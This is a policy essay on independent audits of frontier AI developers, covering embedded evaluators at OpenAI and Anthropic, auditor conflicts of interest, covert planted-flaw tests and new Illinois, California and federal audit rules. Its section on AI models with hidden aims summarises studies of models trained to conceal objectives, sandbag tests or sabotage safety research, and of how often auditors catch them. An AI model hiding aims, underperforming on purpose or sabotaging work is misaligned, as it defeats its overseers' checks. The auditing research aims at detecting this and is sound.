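In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the hack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

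OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations. It did not publish details or link the dismissals to METR or the hack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust", while the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

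Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking safety concerns to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

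The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have legitimate grounds to discipline someone for how they shared information with an auditor, even when sharing it was part of their job. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could deter other employees from talking to evaluators. Some of Boeing's authorised engineers had similar worries about reporting undue pressure. Evaluators are less likely to find faults when employees are afraid to speak openly, even if the evaluators are willing to report what they find.

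### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices on company equipment. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese news report, states that they can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can require some redactions of sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

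In November METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report alarmed some people in the field. Its publication shows that an embedded evaluator can publish something important. It is weaker evidence that METR could publish something Anthropic wanted to hide, because Amodei was already publicly calling for slower AI development.

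OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. The terms vary by evaluator.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Scope | Main limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, on whether models try to subvert control | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
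| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, on OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | OpenAI may redact non-public information; no results on models used only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, with a second review of monitoring planned | METR and OpenAI have not published comparable terms |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

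Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of its terms. The non-profit takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which, like an audit committee, can act on findings that the public never sees.

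The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise from internal use. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users, it could tell the committee but could not include the finding in the public report, where a regulator's staff and the public could read it.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need logs showing the gap or OpenAI's confirmation before it could publish this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Apollo Research's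 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

Critics say this access falls short of an employee's, and Transluce says its own is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

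By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. By saying this publicly with months of the engagement left, Apollo is acting independently of OpenAI. But if it can't reach a conclusion, the public will be no better informed about the models.

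### The EU's definition of a qualified evaluator

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to testing the models themselves. A qualified evaluator must meet three conditions:

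- It has significant expertise in the risk it is assessing, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It has adequate information security.
- It has agreed to protect any confidential business information it needs to see.

Developers are not allowed to store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder for them to prepare a model for the same questions next time. KPMG gained a similar advantage when it used stolen inspection plans to prepare for inspections of its audits.

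The code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, another model that has already been through the necessary assessment, or if the developer searched early but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The three conditions cover competence and secrecy but set no limits on fees, shareholdings, previous employment or the evaluator's hopes of future work. The Digital Services Act or the rules for financial auditors address each of these at least in part. Under the second exception, a shortage of evaluators also reduces scrutiny when developers most need it. A developer could make a shortage more likely by offering terms that a careful evaluator would refuse, although the EU's AI Office could question whether its search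 had been genuine.

### What developers and critics want from evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a report on third-party assessment in 2025. The report treats outside assessment as a complement to the developer's own work, useful for confirming internal results and supplying expertise the developer lacks. It also emphasises the risks of giving outsiders access to sensitive systems and information. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* similarly describes outside assessors as an extra layer of evaluation that protects against "self-confirmation".

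On this view the developer is the evaluator's main audience, so it makes sense for the developer to set the scope and see the results first. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles OpenAI published for its assessors in September 2026 include time to fix problems before findings are published. Computer security researchers commonly give companies such a period, often 90 days. This works because the researchers can publish when the time is up, even if the company objects.

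*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the comparison is weak in one important respect, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, similarly told Curi that the companies' voluntary measures rested only on their goodwill.

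Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the hack, doubts that anyone is ready to audit these risks. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, that developers do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. If she is right, today's evaluators would still lack criteria to apply even if they had legal authority. Her argument supports publishing more of the underlying evidence so that other experts can check it. Redactions make that checking harder.

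These positions conflict mainly over what people who rely on an evaluation may conclude from it, and less over what evaluators should do now. METR's review helped OpenAI find and fix flaws even though OpenAI controlled the terms. A regulator that wanted to rely on such a review would also need to know that the evaluator could have stayed longer, asked other questions and published a less favorable result. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

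### Ties that remain without fees

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs access to the developer's models. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an evaluator that loses access to one company's models loses a large part of its subject, whereas an accounting firm that loses a client can usually find another. Free access can therefore influence an evaluator much as the hope of next year's contract influenced auditors in Gujarat. The developer doesn't have to make threats, because the evaluator knows that the developer can decline the next agreement.

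The pool of experts is also small. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if the METR employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as an accountant doing an audit, METR would probably have to recuse itself. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, the investigator was not judging a spouse's organisation, but the board seat complicates any later work the investigator does on OpenAI.

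People also move between evaluators and AI companies. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and Barnes has said that pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. An evaluator who hopes to work at an AI company might soften a report on it, as an auditor at Enron might have. AI companies can also buy whole firms. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

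AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been close-knit, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models. This is a fair point, because someone who has trained large models knows where to look for faults, and strictly barring former employees could leave evaluators who miss more of them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Experiments with planted flaws can measure that expertise directly.

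A cooling-off period could keep a former Anthropic employee off METR's Anthropic team for a year while that person worked on another developer's models. Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is harder to fix through their own policies, because only a law or a binding contract can stop a developer from ending the relationship after a bad report.

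## Testing auditors with planted flaws

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could repeat the auditor's measurements. Where nobody can do that, a tester can plant a known flaw in a product, document or AI model, give it to the auditor, and check whether the auditor reports the flaw. The tester can also include items without flaws to measure how often the auditor raises a false alarm.

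A planted-flaw test that auditors know about measures whether they can find faults. If they believe the tester is an ordinary client, the test also measures whether they will deny a client approval.

### Covert tests of certifiers and reviewers

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators invented four manufacturers, gave them websites and rented mailboxes, and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. The programme certified 15, rejected two, and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended. One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its claimed energy use was plausible, and officials thought probably nobody had read the description.

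Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. It rejected a fan after officials asked the designated testing body and learned that it had never tested the fan. A similar check kept a light bulb from being approved. For an air cleaner, officials asked whether it met a safety standard and accepted an emailed assurance that it did. EY made a similar mistake at Wirecard when it did not ask the bank directly.

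GAO tested only the checks before certification, not the later tests of products on sale. Energy Star had already announced in December 2009 that laboratories would start testing most kinds of product before certification. Wendt writes in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme overhauled its standards and certification process after GAO's report.

GAO had tested medical ethics boards a year earlier. In the United States, such a board must approve a clinical trial of an experimental drug or device before it starts, and some boards are businesses that researchers can choose between. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that GAO investigators had sent three commercial boards a proposed study of a fictitious device for healing after surgery. The device matched official examples of high-risk devices.

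One of the three boards approved the study unanimously and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The board believed a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the device, though a search of the agency's public database would have exposed it. The other two boards asked for so much evidence that the investigators gave up, and a member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three questioned the researcher's forged CV and medical licence.

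The result shows that a researcher who shopped around could have found a lenient board, which BioWorld reports was one of the concerns behind the congressional request for the test. It does not mean that a third of all boards were lax, because the investigators had picked boards with light initial paperwork. Kutz's team also invented an ethics board and advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a trial involving invasive surgery.

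Coast IRB, which approved the study, announced the following month that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The government made fewer changes. Rules issued before the hearing required more boards to register from July 2009, but the health department had registered the fake board without checking it. Department officials told the investigators that closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

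In 2012 journalists from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph posed as a Chinese company with a new metal hip implant. They had modelled it on one that its maker recalled in 2010 after metal debris damaged patients' tissue. The company's own dossier said that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). EPHA's *New scandal over Medical Devices* (2012) reports that only four of the 14 European notified bodies the journalists approached raised concerns, and three were happy to approve the implant straight away.

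No notified body issued a certificate. *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012), by the BMJ's editor, reports that the journalists submitted the full dossier to one body, which accepted the design and promised approval subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. The BMJ article quoted in *Inseguretat+Ineficàcia en un pack* (2012) identifies this body as EVPU in Slovakia, whose representative corrected the dossier's font but raised no concerns about the design. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions a second provisional approval, in the Czech Republic, and a fee that depended on whether the application passed.

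The hip test comes closest to measuring assessors' willingness to object, because the evidence against the implant was in the application and they needed only to read it. The test added to existing pressure for reform, as the European Commission had published its plan for stricter notified bodies a month earlier.

### Announced tests of laboratories

Laboratories routinely take announced proficiency tests. An organiser sends many laboratories portions of the same material, such as water containing lead, and compares their results with an accepted value. A common score is *z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*, where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers reasonable. If the accepted value is 10 micrograms per litre and *σ* is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 has a *z* of 3.5. By convention, a score from −2 to 2 is satisfactory, and a score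 of 3 or above, or −3 or below, requires corrective action.

These tests are cheap enough to repeat several times a year, and they expose laboratories that cannot do the work. They reveal less about routine work, because staff who recognise the test sample can assign their best analyst or run it twice. The fictitious hip and alarm clock, by contrast, were treated like any paying customer's product.

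### AI models with hidden aims

AI researchers call their version an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that aim. Three of the four auditing teams could study the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it.

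Only one team had restricted access, so the result cannot show whether access or skill made the difference. But it fits the complaint in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators get only black-box access. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents given the same task succeeded 13% of the time, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. Success again depended on tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data.

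Testing one model with one flaw cannot show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run it made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

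| Tools given to the agent | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| The three best tools, which use a second AI model to write varied prompts | 52% to 58% |
| All tools, on the easiest group of models | 51% |
| All tools, on the hardest group of models | 22% |

Tools that read a model's internals helped somewhat on the easiest models but made the agent slightly worse on those best trained to hide their flaws. This seems to conflict with the 2025 game, but AuditBench offered no tool for searching the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often wasted useful evidence because they left a tool unused, followed its false leads, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right clue. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents given summaries describing this misread it as flattery. An AI auditor's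 list of tools is therefore weak evidence of what it will find.

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted flaw, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless decoys. Auditors at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. After 160 hours, they had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the underperformers and wrongly flagged all three decoys. When allowed to train the models further, they found the underperformer they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

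Flaws that a model makes no effort to hide are easier to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A researcher working with an AI agent correctly distinguished three saboteurs from two harmless models within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged the damning conversations individually, but averaging them with some 2,100 others obscured them.

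The newest test, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), used research records, which auditors of a frontier developer would also have to judge. An expert carried out 10 safety projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions, with 33 planted flaws in total. Twenty-five people performed 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each, with AI assistance. They rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They fully identified a flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws. The best AI models fully identified 26% to 32%, but their lead over the human auditors is uncertain because there were so few projects.

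The auditors knew that half the projects were sabotaged, but real sabotage would presumably be much rarer. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of alarms would involve a sabotaged project. A developer would soon learn to ignore such an auditor. More time might help, since 90 minutes is short for auditing a project that could take almost two weeks.

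### How many flaws a test needs

Most of these tests are small. If an auditor finds 9 of 10 planted flaws, its estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The lower limit is the detection rate *p* at which the chance of scoring 9 or 10 is 1 in 40. Solving 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 0.555. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of scoring 9 or lower is 1 in 40. Solving 1 − *p*¹⁰ = 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 0.997. The interval narrows slowly as the test gets longer.

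| Flaws found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

If a regulator licensed every auditor who found at least 9 of 10 planted flaws, an auditor with a true detection rate of 70% would pass about one time in seven, and one with a true rate of 90% would fail about one time in four. An auditor would have to find 29 planted flaws in a row to show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 90%. A short test can still screen out very weak auditors, since one with a detection rate of 40% would pass the 10-flaw test only about once in 600 attempts.

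The calculation assumes that all the flaws are equally hard to find and that finding one does not help an auditor find another. In one of the sabotaged projects, four of five auditors fully identified one serious flaw, and none identified the other two. An auditor's score therefore depends heavily on which flaws the tester picks, and two auditors' scores are comparable only if both auditors faced the same flaws or equally hard ones.

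### What a good score leaves out

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model, while a flaw that develops in ordinary training might be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted flaws could also be harder to find, because their models had learned directly from people trying to fool the auditors. Until someone compares auditors' scores on planted flaws with their performance on natural ones, it is safer to use the scores to rank auditors than to predict how many natural flaws an auditor will catch.

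The tester also has to check that the planted flaw is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. An auditor who reported no flaw in one of the other six might have been right.

Auditors can learn the answers too. People cannot fairly replay an auditing game once they know the hidden aim, and Anthropic acknowledges that it developed and tested its agents on the same game. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and training data, which helps researchers but makes those models unsuitable for a licensing exam. A regulator would need new flaws for each round and would have to keep them secret more effectively than the PCAOB protected its inspection plans, which leaked to KPMG.

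In all of these AI tests, the auditors had no client to lose, so the tests did not show whether they would withhold findings to keep one. TÜV SÜD's engineers at Brumadinho would probably have done well on such a test, since they calculated the dam's weakness correctly before the firm signed the declaration. A covert test can help detect this problem. If an auditor finds 80% of flaws in an announced test but reports only 40% of equally hard ones to clients who seem real, the gap suggests that the auditor suppresses about half of what it finds, or works less carefully when it thinks it isn't being tested.

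Covert tests of the cheaper kinds of AI audit would be fairly easy to run. A regulator could pose as a start-up, submit hiring data with a known bias and no race recorded for most applicants, and see whether the auditor still passes its hiring tool. The regulator would need clear legal authority to deceive auditors. The BMJ asked its ethics committee to approve the fake hip beforehand.

A fake company with only a website and a mailbox could not pass as a frontier developer, so a covert test of a frontier developer's auditor would need a real developer's help. For example, a few of the developer's staff could remove a serious incident from the log but leave the user complaints that led to it. They would have to keep the test secret from the auditor, whom the developer may want to please. Even a single test could be revealing if the regulator also read the auditor's working papers, because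 if the incident appears there but not in the report, the auditor found it and left it out.

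## What Illinois, California and federal proposals require of AI auditors

A regulator needs legal authority over auditors before it can test them. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on who may audit AI developers, and two members of Congress drafted a stricter federal scheme. The White House also announced an agreement under which AI companies would bring in outside assessors.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027 but requires audits only from January 2028. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million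 that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Two connected California laws followed on 9 September. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the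 bill's framework voluntary.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft dated 2 June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require every large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) twice a year. The federal testing centre CAISI would license the IVOs. The draft has no legal force.

Desai writes that the White House accord, released on 29 September, calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether those controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments that differ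 greatly in rigour.

### The legal texts compared

| | Illinois act | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The developer | No rule; reasonable pay allowed | No rule; the assessed company may pay market rates | The developer picks a licensed IVO |
| Barred interests | A financial interest of either party in the other; pay tied to results | Ties likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit | Pay tied to results; the agency also considers other conflicts | Mostly left to regulations |
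| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of using frontier safety experts | The team must jointly have the necessary skills | The agency considers technical expertise | CAISI must approve the IVO's methods |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access | No right of access | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| Contents of the report | Compliance, deviations, internal controls, methods, conflicts of audit staff | Results, remedies for deficiencies, limits of the audit | A yearly report on the IVO's own methods and funding | Compliance and the adequacy of safeguards |
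| Who sees it | The state and the public, with redactions | The auditee | The agency and the legislature | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody | The agency, after a complaint | The agency | CAISI |
| Sanctions on the auditor | None | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of designation | Suspension or loss of licence |

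### Choosing and paying the auditor

None of the texts assigns auditors or pools their fees, both of which the Gujarat experiment did. They also don't require a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for audits of company accounts. In Illinois, a manager could choose the firm that audits their own work.

Illinois and SB 813 both forbid pay that depends on the audit's result. A developer therefore can't openly pay for a favorable verdict, but it can still replace a strict auditor the following year. None of the laws or proposals limits how long an auditor may keep a client or requires the developer to explain a change of auditor. If an Illinois developer dismissed one firm halfway through an audit and hired another, much as Vale replaced Tractebel, the public would see only the second firm's report.

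From 2027, Illinois will charge each large frontier developer its share of the cost of administering the act. The same charge could have included the auditors' fees, but the Illinois General Assembly left those to private contracts.

### Which ties disqualify an auditor

The Illinois act does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers an audit firm's shares in the developer, but it may not cover free use of the developer's models, which several evaluators receive, or an investor who owns part of both organisations. The ban on financial interests applies to the firm, while the report must disclose the conflicts of individual auditors. A firm could therefore argue that an auditor who owns shares in the developer may work on the audit as long as the report discloses them.

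Under AB 1405, an auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and may not evaluate its own work. It may not assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the auditee in the previous 12 months. People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee during the audit.

The law imposes no cooling-off period after the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the auditee days after signing the report. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months, but the final text drops this.

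Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they comply with California's accountancy law and the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. This is reasonable in that accountants already have a detailed code and a board that can revoke their licences. But the exemption also covers the rule on the team's competence and any further professional standards that the agency adopts. If the agency later required auditors to pass a test by finding planted flaws, for example, accounting firms could argue that the requirement didn't apply to them. The accountants' code also requires competence, but it was not written mainly for machine learning.

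SB 813 gives the agency more discretion. When writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The law does not specify how serious a conflict must be before the agency refuses or withdraws a designation.

The federal draft sets the broadest independence test. CAISI could license an IVO only if it found that the IVO had demonstrated independence from the AI industry as a whole, and would have to revoke the licence if a later change compromised that independence. Regulations would set the details, including how IVOs report their sources of funding. The test would be awkward to apply to an IVO that audits only frontier developers and depends on their fees, because nearly all its income would come from the AI industry.

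### Evidence of competence

Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The requirement concerns the firm's history, so it doesn't guarantee that such a person works on a particular audit. It could also exclude a new firm founded by excellent researchers who had never employed anyone. In practice, the developer decides whether the firm qualifies, and the Attorney General could challenge the choice afterwards.

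The Illinois audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have general standards for attestation work, but nobody has settled how to audit a frontier developer, so careful and careless firms could both claim to have complied.

California's registry will show what auditors claim about themselves. Each auditor must list its certifications, the laws it audits against and the standards it applies. It must also submit a procedure that explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, though it may redact trade secrets. The law does not require an exam, an inspection or minimum experience before registration.

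Registered auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for these audits. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but the law does not require that statement in the advertisements. Some customers will probably mistake the number for a sign of approval, much as they may mistake a certified management system for a certified product.

Customers could learn more from an auditor's IVO designation under SB 813, because applicants must submit their benchmarks, metrics and methods, along with documents that let the agency verify the application. A company in Illinois that wanted a credible auditor could choose a California IVO, although the criteria for designation may not be available until the day the Illinois audits begin.

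The federal draft sets the most demanding test for a licence. CAISI would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant audits acceptably mitigate each kind of catastrophic risk. It would have to revoke the licence if technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, or if models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard. Judging IVOs by outcomes is sensible in principle, but catastrophes are rare, so a weak IVO could operate for years before one exposed it. Testing whether IVOs find deliberately planted flaws would provide evidence sooner.

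### Compliance or adequate safety

An Illinois auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and much of the act requires the developer to follow a framework it writes itself. Suppose a developer's framework includes a test for biological weapons knowledge before every release. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test and acted on the result, but the act does not require the auditor to decide whether the test was hard enough or whether the threshold for concern was too high.

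Auditors have to examine whether the company follows its framework, which is better than only checking that one exists. They must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. But a developer can make compliance easier by promising less in its framework, as with certificates under ISO/IEC 42001.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft would have the IVO judge the safeguards themselves. It defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. On the simplest reading, the IVO would compare expected values:

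net expected benefit = expected benefit − (chance of catastrophe × loss if it happens)

Suppose a model is worth $5 billion a year to society but could cause a catastrophe costing $100 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $10 million, and the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. If the chance is 1 in 10, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model fails. It breaks even at a 5% chance a year, which most people would consider alarmingly high. A model worth $10 billion a year would break even at 10%.

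CAISI could set stricter minimum requirements for audits by regulation. There is no agreed method for calculating the chance of most AI catastrophes, so without such requirements an IVO would have great freedom to choose the estimate that gave the desired answer. Cotra's objection that developers make few standardised claims for an outsider to verify applies strongly here. The Illinois audit addresses an easier but less important question, so its answers will be more reliable.

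### Access to evidence

Illinois auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The act does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models. A court might count some of these as necessary, but the federal draft explicitly gives IVOs access to personnel, systems and records.

Developers in Illinois may require the auditor to work on their premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Model weights and descriptions of security flaws warrant care, but an auditor who can't take notes or keep copies may have few records of the audit. PCAOB inspections depend on detailed records, and without them a later reviewer in Illinois would have difficulty establishing how many incident reports the auditor had read.

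AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. If a California developer's Illinois audit also fell under AB 1405, the auditor could find it hard to obey both the retention rule and the developer's restrictions. This overlap is plausible because an audit of the framework that both Illinois and California require would examine controls that the company also needs under California law. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes the Illinois act as largely mirroring California's law on frontier developers.

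California's AB 1405 gives auditors no right to evidence, but their reports must describe material gaps in what they could see. The federal draft has a similar rule. An Illinois report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers may have to work out what the developer withheld.

### Who reads the report

In Illinois the auditor delivers the report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

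The state can request the report, but the developer can make the same redactions to the copy it provides. An official who suspects that a developer has redacted an embarrassing finding as a trade secret can't simply demand the unredacted report. Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state might sometimes obtain one. The developer has to keep the original for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit.

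AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee, which may keep an unfavorable report private. New York's hiring law had the same weakness. A customer or another law could still require the auditee to hand over the report.

Under the federal draft, the IVO would send its full report directly to CAISI, so the developer could not edit it first. The IVO would have seven days to report learning that one of its conclusions no longer held, and seven days to notify the Attorney General if a developer's breach posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The public would learn much less than CAISI, because the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests and CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of findings across developers. Compared with the federal draft, Illinois gives the public more information and the regulator less.

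### Who checks the auditor

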